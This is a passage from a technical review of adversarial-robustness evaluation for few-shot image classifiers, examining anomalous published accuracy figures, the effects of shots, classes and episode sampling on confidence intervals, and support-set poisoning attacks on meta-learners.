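*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) identifies such signs in the results for Sabre, a defence published at a leading security conference. Sabre filters each input before classifying it. On recordings of spoken commands, its designers reported that accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under PGD-20. They also reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, where no classifier can do better than guessing.

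The evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate, although the gradient was already usable. Carlini changed one line to remove the estimate, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to 0%. The designers' earlier reply can't explain a fall to zero after a change to the gradient. They had said that PGD can look weaker than FGSM when the code keeps altering an image that already fools the classifier, which does happen in the faulty attack libraries that Pintor and colleagues tested.

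A defence can also pass the checks. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a model with 76.31% accuracy after one PGD step and 43.65% after twenty. Accuracy was 59.17% on adversarial images made using another network, so the white-box attack was stronger. It fell to 10.70% at a perturbation size of 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255. Random search found no further errors, but it covered only 100 points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

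Passing these checks doesn't prove that a figure is right. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no sign of masked gradients in tests, yet their robustness was overestimated because one term of the loss dominated the gradient and led the attack in a poor direction. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient".

### R-MAML: 44.75% under FGSM, 45.78% under PGD-20

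Dong and colleagues (2022) tested R-MAML with ResNet-12 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet and measured 44.75% accuracy under FGSM and 45.78% under PGD-20, each with a 95% interval of ±0.38 points. If the two attacks ran on separate episodes, the interval for the difference is about ±0.54 points, roughly half the 1.03-point gap. Different episodes therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, though an occasional odd result is to be expected among 36 comparisons. The paper's only other case of higher accuracy under PGD-20 is also for R-MAML, on 1-shot tasks with the 64-channel network (25.12% under FGSM and 25.69% under PGD-20).

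The figures can't have come from R-MAML's original paper, because Wang and colleagues tested at 2/255 with PGD-10. A fault in the attack is possible, but it would have to affect R-MAML more than AQ and GR, because PGD-20 lowered accuracy more than FGSM in all 24 tests of those two methods in the paper that reports the figures. This could happen if the code discards successes from earlier steps and PGD moves past them more often on R-MAML.

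Gradient masking is another possible explanation, but the kind caused by one-step training would widen PGD's advantage over FGSM, not reverse it. Wang and colleagues train R-MAML with one-step attacks by default, which can teach a model to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 model on FGSM images at 16/255. It scored 71.0% on clean images, 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 0% under PGD. The 2024 RESISTANCE paper also lists an R-MAML model that has the same clean accuracy, 62.75%, but says it was trained with a multi-step attack.

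Whatever the cause, 45.78% overestimates R-MAML's robustness, since CW and AutoAttack both gave lower figures. With ResNet-12 in the 1-shot setting, R-MAML's accuracy is 27.46% under PGD-20 but 33.47% under CW, although CW is always the stronger of the two attacks against AQ and GR with the same backbone. CW doesn't have to be stronger than PGD-20, but a six-point difference suggests that at least one of them works badly on R-MAML.

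To find out why FGSM appears stronger than PGD-20, an experimenter could run both on the same saved episodes and keep every successful attack. If the reversal disappears, different episodes or discarded successes probably caused it. If FGSM still succeeds on many images where PGD-20 fails, the experimenter could next try smaller PGD steps and Square Attack. Errors that only Square Attack finds would be strong evidence of gradient masking.

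### R-MAML: 15.91% under CW, 18.75% under AutoAttack

The RESISTANCE paper by Dong and colleagues reports that R-MAML with Conv-4 scored 17.67% under PGD-20, 15.91% under CW and 18.75% under AutoAttack on 5-shot FC100. This is the only one of the paper's 72 comparisons in which AutoAttack is weaker than PGD-20.

AutoAttack is weaker than CW in four of the 72 comparisons. Two are for GR, with differences of 0.07 and 0.30 points, which could be sampling error. The other two are for R-MAML on FC100, with differences of 1.07 and 2.84 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if they are similar to those in the 2022 paper, sampling error would not usually produce differences as large as the two for R-MAML.

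The 2022 paper didn't test on FC100, so the FC100 figures can't have been copied from it. The three attacks may still have been run on different episodes, or on differently trained copies of R-MAML.

An incomplete version of AutoAttack could also be responsible. The default settings for its targeted attacks don't suit five classes, so the experimenters may have left those attacks out. AutoAttack would then have lacked the attacks most similar to CW. That would help explain why CW was stronger than AutoAttack, but not why PGD-20 was, since APGD on cross-entropy would still have run.

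Gradient masking is a poor explanation here because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. If masking were the problem, AutoAttack should lower accuracy more than PGD and CW, as it does for R-MAML on CIFAR-FS with the same backbone.

All three FC100 figures are below the 20% that a constant answer would score, so their order makes no practical difference to a user of R-MAML. The order matters more for deciding how far to trust the AutoAttack column. AutoAttack can print the accuracy remaining after each of its attacks, and a reader with that log could check whether any attack was missing. Running all three evaluations on one trained model and one set of episodes would show whether the reversal is real. Until then, 15.91% is the best available upper bound on robust accuracy, if the three figures describe the same model.

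### AQ: 44.80% with one start, 46.57% with twenty

Goldblum and colleagues report that AQ with R2-D2 scored 44.80% on 5-shot CIFAR-FS under PGD-20 with one random start, but their appendix gives 46.57% with 20 restarts. Adding restarts cannot raise accuracy if both tests used the same model and images and the single run was one of the twenty. On Mini-ImageNet, restarts lowered AQ's accuracy, as expected.

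The 1.77-point rise is far larger than the paper's standard error of at most 0.13 points. Gradient masking can't explain the rise, because even if it made the additional starts useless, the first start's successes would still count. A mistake in combining the runs isn't a good explanation either, since averaging the twenty runs or keeping only the last should give about 44.80%.

Something else probably differed between the tests, perhaps the trained model or the attack settings. In the same paper, versions of AQ that use the TRADES loss score between 45.59% and 46.54% on this task with one start, so a retrained AQ could plausibly score a point or two higher as well.

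The 46.57% figure could also be a transcription error. The appendix gives AQ's accuracy under another attack, DeepFool, as 14.45% on both Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, whereas the other models' DeepFool figures differ between the datasets. The match may be a copying error or a coincidence, and it doesn't show that 46.57% is wrong.

AQ passes the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. Its accuracy was 59.68% on images crafted against an adversarially trained ResNet-12, well above the 44.80% under direct attack. The restart anomaly is therefore no reason to suspect masking in AQ. An experimenter could resolve the anomaly by attacking one saved model from one start, then adding nineteen more starts on the same images. If accuracy still rose, the code would have to contain an error.

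### GR: 42.43% at 16/255

GR's 5-shot accuracy on Mini-ImageNet under PGD falls with every increase in the budget, so it violates none of the relations, but it falls much more slowly than AQ's. The table compares the few-shot models with five ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that Gomes tested. Two of the five, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, showed signs of masking. Accuracies are in per cent, and the fourth column gives accuracy at 16/255 as a share of accuracy at 8/255.

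| Model | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Share kept | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 27% | 27.5 |
| PGD-trained at 16/255 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 61% | 33.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues' 2020 defence | 65.0 | 37.0 | 57% | 61.5 |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5 | 61.5 | 91% | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5 | 70.0 | 95% | 39.0 |
| AQ (few-shot) | 30.80 | 8.13 | 26% | 25.72 |
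| R-MAML (few-shot) | 45.78 | 38.25 | 84% | 36.12 |
| GR (few-shot) | 50.71 | 42.43 | 84% | 47.59 |

GR's share kept is closer to those of the two suspect models than to those of the others. The last column, however, gives less reason to suspect GR. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by only 3.12 points, compared with 28.5 for Feature Scatter and 34.5 for Adversarial Interpolation. A 5-way task also has fewer wrong classes and a higher constant-answer baseline than CIFAR-10, which should make the curve flatter. Dong and colleagues also included GR's feature-cleaning component when they attacked it, so the attack didn't overlook that part of the defence.

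A flat curve can also come from a weak attack. In *RobustBlack* (2024), adversarially trained models did not collapse under black-box attacks even at much larger budgets, and only one attack had a success rate above 30% at extremely large budgets.

PGD-20 seems too weak at 16/255. In the 2024 paper, AutoAttack lowered GR's accuracy to 40.92% at 12/255. If both papers tested the same model on comparable episodes, GR's true robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most about 41%, below the 42.43% measured with PGD. The evidence is clearer for R-MAML, which scored 38.25% under PGD at 16/255 but 36.12% under AutoAttack at only 8/255.

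This correction doesn't remove GR's advantage over AQ. Under AutoAttack, GR's accuracy at 12/255 is still 78% of its accuracy at 4/255, so much of its resistance to larger changes is probably real. It is unknown how much of that resistance remains at 16/255, and running AutoAttack at that budget would give a better estimate. The experimenter could then raise the budget to half the pixel scale, where any accuracy above 20% would prove that the attack was failing.

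## The number of examples, classes and test episodes

Robust accuracy depends on the test tasks as well as the attack. Under PGD-20 at 8/255 on Mini-ImageNet, the GR network of Dong and colleagues scores 35.18% on 1-shot tasks and 50.71% on 5-shot tasks. The four extra images per class add 15.53 points, whereas halving the perturbation budget would add only 6.41 points to the 5-shot score.

### How support images steady the head

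The head estimates each class from its support images. ProtoNet, for example, averages their features. If a feature varies between images of a class with standard deviation σ, the average of K images typically differs from the true class mean by about σ/√K. With five images, the typical error is 45% of the error with one.

To see how this affects both accuracies, suppose there are two classes and each image has a single feature, normally distributed with mean −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and standard deviation 1 for both. The head averages K support images of each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearer average. The attacker can move the query's feature by up to 0.5 but does not change the support images.

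| Support images per class | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 61.5% | 82% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 68.3% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82% |

With one support image per class, the boundary between the classes often lies too far to one side. In about 8% of tasks the two averages are in the wrong order, and the head then gets most queries wrong. Five images make both problems rarer. The features and the attacker's reach are the same in every row, so higher robust accuracy at five shots doesn't mean the backbone is more robust.

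Extra shots don't improve robust accuracy if the attacker can move features almost anywhere. In tests by Goldblum and colleagues on Mini-ImageNet, going from one to five shots raised the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained MetaOptNet from 60.65% to 78.12%, but its robust accuracy stayed at 0.00%.

### One shot and five shots in the published results

The table combines PGD-20 figures from Goldblum and colleagues with AutoAttack figures from the RESISTANCE paper by Dong and colleagues. All are for 5-way tasks at 8/255. "Ratio" means robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

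| Model and dataset | Attack | 1-shot clean | 1-shot robust | Ratio | 5-shot clean | 5-shot robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ with R2-D2, Mini-ImageNet | PGD-20 | 37.91 | 20.59 | 54% | 57.87 | 31.52 | 54% |
| AQ with R2-D2, CIFAR-FS | PGD-20 | 52.38 | 32.33 | 62% | 69.25 | 44.80 | 65% |
| AQ with MetaOptNet, Mini-ImageNet | PGD-20 | 43.74 | 18.37 | 42% | 60.71 | 28.08 | 46% |
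| AQ with ResNet-12, Mini-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 41.89 | 17.81 | 43% | 64.47 | 25.72 | 40% |
| GR with ResNet-12, Mini-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 45.81 | 32.61 | 71% | 64.60 | 47.59 | 74% |
| RESISTANCE with ResNet-12, Mini-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 50.28 | 33.71 | 67% | 68.79 | 50.52 | 73% |
| RESISTANCE with ResNet-12, CIFAR-FS | AutoAttack | 55.78 | 41.57 | 75% | 74.83 | 58.76 | 79% |
| R-MAML with ResNet-12, CIFAR-FS | AutoAttack | 41.78 | 25.27 | 60% | 65.61 | 27.77 | 42% |

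Clean and robust accuracy both rise with the number of shots in every row, but the ratio between them changes differently across methods. It hardly changes for AQ with R2-D2 on Mini-ImageNet, and it rises for RESISTANCE, which fits a logistic-regression head to the support features of each task. R-MAML gains 23.83 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS but only 2.50 points of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy at 5 shots therefore can't be predicted from robust accuracy at 1 shot, even when a method's clean accuracy is known at both.

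Some of these comparisons also differ in more than the test. Dong and colleagues point out that methods that train on episodes need a separate model for each number of shots, so the 1-shot and 5-shot figures for AQ and R-MAML may come from differently trained networks. GR's figures come from a single network.

### What a constant answer scores

Giving the same answer for every image scores 1/N in a balanced N-way task, or 20% with five classes. A real model must beat this score to be useful, but its measured accuracy can be lower because its answers vary from image to image, and an attacker can exploit this to push accuracy as low as zero.

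AQ with R2-D2 keeps 54% of its clean accuracy under attack in both the 1-shot and 5-shot tests, but the two results differ after subtracting the 20% that a constant answer would score. In the 1-shot test, the model's lead over the constant answer falls from 17.91 points on clean images to 0.59 points under attack, so it keeps 3% of its lead. In the 5-shot test, the lead falls from 37.87 to 11.52 points, so it keeps 30%. A stronger attack may remove even the 0.59 points, since AQ with ResNet-12 fell from 20.53% under PGD-20 to 17.81% under AutoAttack.

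The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can make the worst model look like the best. Goldblum and colleagues' AQ version of MAML scored 21.42% on clean 1-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks and 17.9% under attack. Its ratio is 84%, higher than any in the table, because the model had learned so little that an attack could not lower its accuracy much.

Robust accuracy below the 20% floor is common in 1-shot tests. Goldblum and colleagues compared AQ with adversarial training on all classes at once, using four learners for each. Under PGD-20 on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, seven of the eight models scored below 20%, and the eighth, R2-D2, scored 20.59%. In the RESISTANCE paper, 8 of the 36 AutoAttack figures for 1-shot tasks are below 20%, compared with 2 of the 36 for 5-shot tasks. Ranking two methods at 16% and 18% is of little use, because a user who expected every image to be attacked would do better by guessing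 at random.

A model below the floor may still be worth using if attacks are rare. If an attacker alters a share p of the images, overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{CA}+p\,\mathrm{RA}$$

where CA and RA are clean and robust accuracy. For AQ with ResNet-12 on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, with 41.89% clean and 17.81% under AutoAttack, this stays above 20% until the attacker alters about 91% of the images.

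### The number of classes

Adding classes lowers chance accuracy and makes the task harder. With ProtoNet, a class's score depends only on the query and that class's average embedding. A query is therefore robust in a 5-way task exactly when it is robust in each of the four 2-way tasks that pair its true class with one rival. Adding a class can remove queries from the robust set but can't add any.

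The effect could be large. Suppose the model scores a query's correct class above any given wrong class with probability 90% when the query is clean and 80% when it is attacked, independently for each wrong class.

| Classes | Constant answer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 38.7% | 13.4% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 22.9% | 4.4% |

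Real accuracies should fall more slowly than those in the table, because the results against different rival classes aren't independent. An atypical picture of a dog is likely to be vulnerable to several rival classes at once, so adding a second one lowers accuracy less than adding the first. The table still shows why 40% can be a good result in a 10-way task but a poor one in a 2-way task, where it is worse than always choosing the same class.

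Tasks with the same number of classes can also differ in difficulty. FC100's 20 test classes fall into four groups of related classes, so every 5-way episode includes at least two classes from the same group. RESISTANCE scores 34.66% under AutoAttack on 5-shot FC100 and 58.76% on CIFAR-FS, although the images in both come from CIFAR-100. The training classes differ too, so the mix of classes in each episode explains only part of this gap.

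Most studies of robust few-shot learning fix the number of classes at five. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws between 2 and 15 classes for each task in most of its datasets, and varies the number of support images from class to class. If the queries are balanced, giving the same answer to every query would average 16.6% accuracy over the possible task sizes. This floor is higher than the 1/8.5, or 11.8%, for a task of average size, because small tasks have very high floors. An experimenter who varies the number of classes should average the floor in the same way as the accuracy. With unbalanced queries, the best constant answer is the most frequent class.

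### Training shots and test shots

Researchers usually train and test episodic methods with the same number of shots. Duan, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, tested whether this is best for robust versions of MAML. They trained with two or six support images per class and tested on 1-shot and 5-shot tasks. In training, they used clean support images and weighted the losses on clean and attacked queries equally.

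Their attack budgets differ from those in the tables above. On Mini-ImageNet they trained and tested at 2/255, and on CIFAR-FS they trained at 10/255 and tested at 8/255. They trained with one-step FGSM attacks and tested with PGD-10. The next table gives their Mini-ImageNet results in per cent and compares them with R-MAML, which uses the same number of shots in training and testing.

| Backbone | Training shots | 1-shot clean | 1-shot robust | 5-shot clean | 5-shot robust |
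|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | Same as test (R-MAML) | 37.16 | 27.87 | 55.85 | 36.30 |
| Four-layer | 2 | 41.68 | 28.12 | 53.37 | 37.38 |
| Four-layer | 6 | 43.82 | 26.71 | 57.03 | 35.84 |
| ResNet-12 | Same as test (R-MAML) | 50.71 | 31.14 | 67.84 | 44.79 |
| ResNet-12 | 2 | 52.78 | 32.57 | 67.07 | 45.12 |
| ResNet-12 | 6 | 53.00 | 30.88 | 68.72 | 43.73 |

The rows for two and six training shots separate the effect of training shots from that of test shots. With the four-layer network, going from one test shot to five raises clean accuracy by 11.69 or 13.21 points, depending on the training, and robust accuracy by just over 9 points. Going from two training shots to six raises clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points but lowers robust accuracy by about 1.5 points. The number of test shots therefore accounts for most of the difference between typical 1-shot and 5-shot results.

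For 1-shot tasks, training with more shots recovers much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. With the four-layer network, an undefended MAML model scored 45.00% on clean images and 0.60% under attack, while R-MAML scored 37.16% on clean images. Training the robust model with six shots raised clean accuracy to 43.82% but lowered robust accuracy by 1.16 points. The gain is smaller with ResNet-12 because R-MAML's clean accuracy is already within 2.56 points of the undefended model's 53.27%.

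Duan and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied learned features. They counted the principal components, or independent directions of variation, needed to account for 90% of the variance in the features of clean images. With one training shot, ordinary MAML needed 80 and robust MAML only 22. Six shots raised the robust model's count to 86. They also found that extra training shots lowered ordinary MAML's clean accuracy on 1-shot tasks, which fits the idea that the robust model had too few components and the ordinary model had enough. This evidence is only correlational, because they didn't change the number of components while holding everything else fixed.

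The small loss of robust accuracy from two to six training shots is fairly believable because it appears with both backbones and again on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, where it is 2.85 points (36.47% to 33.62%). On 1-shot tasks, R-MAML scores 0.25 points lower than training with two shots, but an average over 2,000 test tasks isn't precise enough to interpret a difference that small.

### How precise 2,000 episodes are

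If the 150,000 queries in 2,000 episodes were independent and half the answers were right, the 95% interval would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{150{,}000}}=\pm 0.25\ \text{points}$$

Goldblum and colleagues calculate their standard error this way. The GR paper's ±0.40 on Mini-ImageNet instead reflects how much accuracy varies between episodes.

The second interval is wider because queries in one episode share a support set. If the only support picture of a dog shows it half hidden behind a sofa, all 15 dog queries suffer. For T episodes with m queries each, the variance of the average is

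$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)=\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the classifier's underlying accuracy across episodes, and σ_w² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result within an episode. An interval of ±0.40 over 2,000 episodes implies that single-episode accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. With 75 independent queries per episode, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 5.8 points. The remaining variance corresponds to a σ_b of about 7 points and arises because some episodes are harder than others. The 150,000 queries therefore give about as much information as 60,000 independent ones.

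Adding queries to each episode reduces only the second term. With unlimited queries per episode, the interval would still be ±0.31, while doubling the number of episodes would reduce it to ±0.28. Attacking more episodes is therefore a better use of spare computing time than attacking more queries in each.

The danger is much greater with very few episodes. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier studies of large pre-trained models for reporting averages over one task or a few, usually three, without error bars, and call the result a "sampling lottery". Their own benchmark uses 600 tasks per dataset. When they adapted one such model to 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, the 95% range for accuracy on a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%. Testing GR on three episodes would have given its average a standard error of about 5 points, enough to hide most of the differences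 between methods in the tables above. The warning also matters for CLIP studies, which use 1 to 16 shots.

### Episodes that reuse the same images

Even ±0.40 covers only the choice of episodes, not the choice of images. Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed interval. Their open interval also covers new images from the same source, and they calculate it by drawing episodes without reusing any image until the dataset runs out.

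The comparison of the two used clean accuracy, with 600 episodes for the closed intervals. The figures below are for CLIP features with a logistic-regression head on 5-way 5-shot tasks.

| Dataset | Test images | Closed interval | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | ±0.49 | ±0.89 |
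| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | ±0.78 | ±0.63 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

Closed intervals are far too narrow on small datasets. On the two largest datasets, they are wider than the open ones because 600 episodes use only a fraction of the images. The paper states that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times wider than open ones, but in its results they are narrower on seven of the nine datasets.

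With 12,000 test images, Mini-ImageNet is close to Omniglot and Fungi. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 images, so there are enough for 120 episodes without repeating any. If the accuracies of these episodes had the same standard deviation as GR's, 9.1 points, the interval would be ±1.63, four times the published ±0.40. Reusing images helps average out unlucky support sets, so the real uncertainty about new images probably lies between these two values. Neither interval fully accounts for uncertainty about new classes, because each of the 20 test classes would still appear in about 30 of the 120 episodes.

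When images can't be reused, fewer queries per class leave images for more episodes but make each episode's accuracy noisier. Lafargue and colleagues found that the best number was about one query per class for 1-shot tasks, five for 5-shot and seven for 10-shot, rather than 15. On Mini-ImageNet, using five queries per class instead of 15 would allow 240 episodes instead of 120, and by the formula above the interval for GR would shrink slightly, from ±1.63 to ±1.54. It would also reduce the number of images to attack from 9,000 to 6,000, which would save time with an attack as slow as AutoAttack.

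### Comparing methods on the same episodes

Wide intervals need not prevent a clear comparison. An episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for another, so an experimenter can test both on the same episodes and average the difference in accuracy. For methods with accuracies A and B on an episode,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

When two methods are tested on separate episodes, the covariance between their accuracies is zero. On shared episodes it is usually positive, and the difficulty common to both methods cancels out of the difference between their accuracies. Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on a set of traffic signs. With that correlation, two methods with intervals of ±0.40 each would have an interval of ±0.32 for their difference, compared with ±0.57 on separate episodes.

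With open intervals, 57 of 135 comparisons across nine datasets had a clear winner. Pairing raised this to 94, and choosing a better number of queries raised it to 97. In one comparison on the traffic signs, closed intervals showed a fine-tuned model to be significantly better than a nearest-average classifier on CLIP features, but the paired test on episodes without repeated images showed it to be significantly worse.

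Pairing also works for robust accuracy, because the models share the same support sets and original queries even though the attacker alters the queries differently for each model. It would suit a close comparison such as GR against DFSL. A later paper can pair its results with earlier ones only if the experimenter published the accuracy on each episode, or at least the list of images in it, rather than just the average.

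A paired test can also find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter in most uses. Luo and colleagues, for example, compared fine-tuning all of a model's weights with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. LoRA was ahead by 0.85 points on average over ten datasets (p = 9 × 10⁻⁷), though they found no significant difference on six of the ten.

Those six results are weaker evidence than they seem. Luo and colleagues report 600 tasks per dataset, but their effect sizes and p-values don't fit that number. In a paired test, the t statistic is the effect size times the square root of the number of tasks. On CIFAR-100, an effect size of 0.55 over 600 tasks would give a t of about 13 and a p-value far below the reported 0.0003. The figures fit about 50 tasks per dataset, and a test with so few could easily miss a real difference of one point.

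### Training runs and adaptation settings

All of these intervals treat the trained network as fixed. Retraining it from a different random initialization would change its robust accuracy, and attacking more episodes doesn't measure the size of that change. The intervals in the GR paper come from 2,000 episodes, so they don't include this variation.

If repeated training runs had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods with one run each would vary by about ±2.8 points at the 95% level, nearly five times the ±0.57 from sampling separate episodes. RESISTANCE's lead of 7.85 points over GR on 5-shot CIFAR-FS would be well outside that range. Its lead of 2.93 points on Mini-ImageNet would be only just outside it, and the order of GR and DFSL would be uncertain. Three or more training runs per method would provide an estimate of the standard deviation to use instead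 of this assumed value.

The settings used to adapt to each task also cause variation. A learner that fine-tunes a network needs a learning rate and a number of passes over the support images. Researchers often choose these on a large labelled validation set from the target dataset, which someone with five images per class wouldn't have. Luo and colleagues call this the "validation set illusion". In ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, the best number of passes ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the backbone differed by a factor of 25. Cross-validation on the support set is impossible with one image per class, because there is nothing to hold out.

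Their solution is to avoid choosing. They adapt the model once with each of N settings and average the class scores:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x)$$

Here g_i(x) denotes the scores that the model adapted with setting i gives to image x. On EuroSAT, nine combinations of learning rates gave clean accuracies from 42.48% to 71.01%, averaging 59.98%. Averaging the scores g_i(x) gave 70.21%, almost as good as the best combination, without any validation images. On a dataset of aircraft, the averaged scores reached 63.39%, compared with 61.92% for the best single combination. Each figure comes from only 50 tasks, but the gap between 70.21% and the 59.98% average is large.

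Luo and colleagues measured only clean accuracy and left adversarial attacks to future work. Using their method to measure robust accuracy would also change the attack, because the classifier under test would be the average of N adapted models. PGD would have to follow the gradient of the averaged scores, which takes N times as much computation per step. Attacking only one of the adapted models and then testing the average would probably overstate the average's robust accuracy.

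## Which images are attacked and what the attacker knows

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far come from attacks on query images. A few-shot classifier learns from its support images just before use, so an attacker can also lower its accuracy by altering those images and leaving the query images unchanged. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, altered a fifth of the support images and cut a learner's accuracy on aircraft photographs from 78.5% to 7.2%.

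### One episode, two places to attack

A 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images and 75 queries. In a query attack, the learner fits its head to clean support images, and the attacker then runs 75 separate searches, one per query. In a support attack, the attacker alters some of the 25 support images before the learner fits its head, and the queries stay clean. An attacker can also do both. With Δ for the changes to the support images, the accuracies on one episode are

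$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{query}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\min_{\delta}\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x+\delta)=y\},\qquad \mathrm{RA}_{\text{support}}=\min_{\Delta}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\{f_{S+\Delta}(x)=y\}$$

In the support attack, the minimum is outside the sum because the attacker must use the same altered support set for all 75 queries. Attacking only one query is easier because the attacker can choose Δ for that query alone.

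To compare the two attacks, suppose ProtoNet describes each image by a single number. A query has the value 0, its true class averages −3, the nearest wrong class averages 4, and the other three classes are far away. The boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at 0.5, so ProtoNet classifies the query correctly. The attacker can change any image's value by up to 0.6.

| Images altered | How far the query moves relative to the boundary | Misclassified (needs more than 0.5) |
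|---|---|---|
| The query | 0.60 | Yes |
| One support image of the true class | 0.06 | No |
| All five support images of the true class | 0.30 | No |
| All ten support images of the two classes | 0.60 | Yes |
| The query and one support image | 0.66 | Yes |

Changing one support image has a tenth of the effect of changing the query by the same amount, because the image makes up a fifth of its class average and the boundary moves half as far as the average does. But an attacker who can replace a support image altogether can cause the error by moving its value by more than 5.

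### Poisoning through the adaptation step

Adversarial support poisoning, the attack by Oldewage and colleagues, applies PGD to the altered support images jointly. The attacker needs some labelled queries of the same classes, called seed queries. At each step, the attack adapts the learner to the current support images, measures the loss on the seed queries and backpropagates it through the adaptation to the support pixels. The attack aims to find a set of images that together mislead the learner on queries the attacker has never seen.

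The simpler "swap" baseline runs an ordinary query attack and then uses the altered queries as support images. It takes much less compute because it doesn't differentiate through the adaptation.

The main test used Simple CNAPs, a learner that adjusts its backbone to each task and classifies by class averages. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets, and three other datasets. The attacker altered 20% of the support images in every class, with ε = 0.05, which the paper defines as 5% of the full pixel range (about 13/255). All figures are accuracies in per cent.

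| Dataset | Clean | Poisoned, seed queries | Poisoned, unseen queries | Swap, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 65.3 | 11.7 | 21.3 | 51.2 |

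Scoring the attack on unseen queries is fairer because a real attacker rarely knows which images the classifier will later receive. Scoring it on its own seed queries would make the learner look almost 10 points worse on average.

Meta-Dataset varies the number of shots from task to task, so these averages don't show how the damage depends on the number of shots. For a learner that averages features, the share of poisoned images matters more than their number. If the attacker moves every poisoned image equally far in the same direction, poisoning 20% of a class shifts the class average by the same amount at 5 shots as at 50. A single poisoned image shifts it only a tenth as far at 50 shots as at 5.

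The effect of the share of the support set that is poisoned is less clear. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3, poisoning the whole support set left 3.2% accuracy and poisoning half of it left 3.6%, so poisoning the second half made almost no difference. A variant of the attack that kept changing the clean support images left 6.3% with half the set poisoned and 32.4% with a fifth. But clean accuracy in those last two tests also differed (55.7% in one and 68.8% in the other), so the tasks must have differed as well.

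On ImageNet, the attack left 16.0% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 20.1% at ε = 0.3, although a larger budget should not leave higher accuracy. Clean accuracy was 2 points lower in the test at 0.3, which makes the reversal stranger. The step size grew in proportion to ε, so the steps may have been too coarse at 0.3. Whatever the cause, 20.1% overestimates robust accuracy at that budget. The paper also calls changes at ε = 0.3 mostly imperceptible, but by its own definition they can reach about 76/255 per pixel value.

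### When the attacker doesn't know the network

All the figures above are for a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. Oldewage and colleagues also made poisoned images on one network and used them against others. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results in per cent, with ε = 0.3 and half the support set poisoned.

| Network under attack | Clean | Poisoning | Swap |
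|---|---|---|---|
| The network used to craft the attack | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| The same backbone without its adjustment to each task | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| A separately trained backbone | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

Switching off one component of the same backbone removed most of the damage. The attack seems to rely on details of how one particular network adapts, and once those change it is no better than swap. Giving the attacker the other network's predictions on the support images lowered accuracy on the separately trained backbone from 28.9% to 19.2%, but accuracy under swap fell almost as much, from 29.9% to 21.4%.

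Oldewage and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers too poorly to be used in real life. That may be true of the tailored attack, but the one that needs less computation still removed a quarter of the separately trained network's accuracy, though it made large changes to half the support set.

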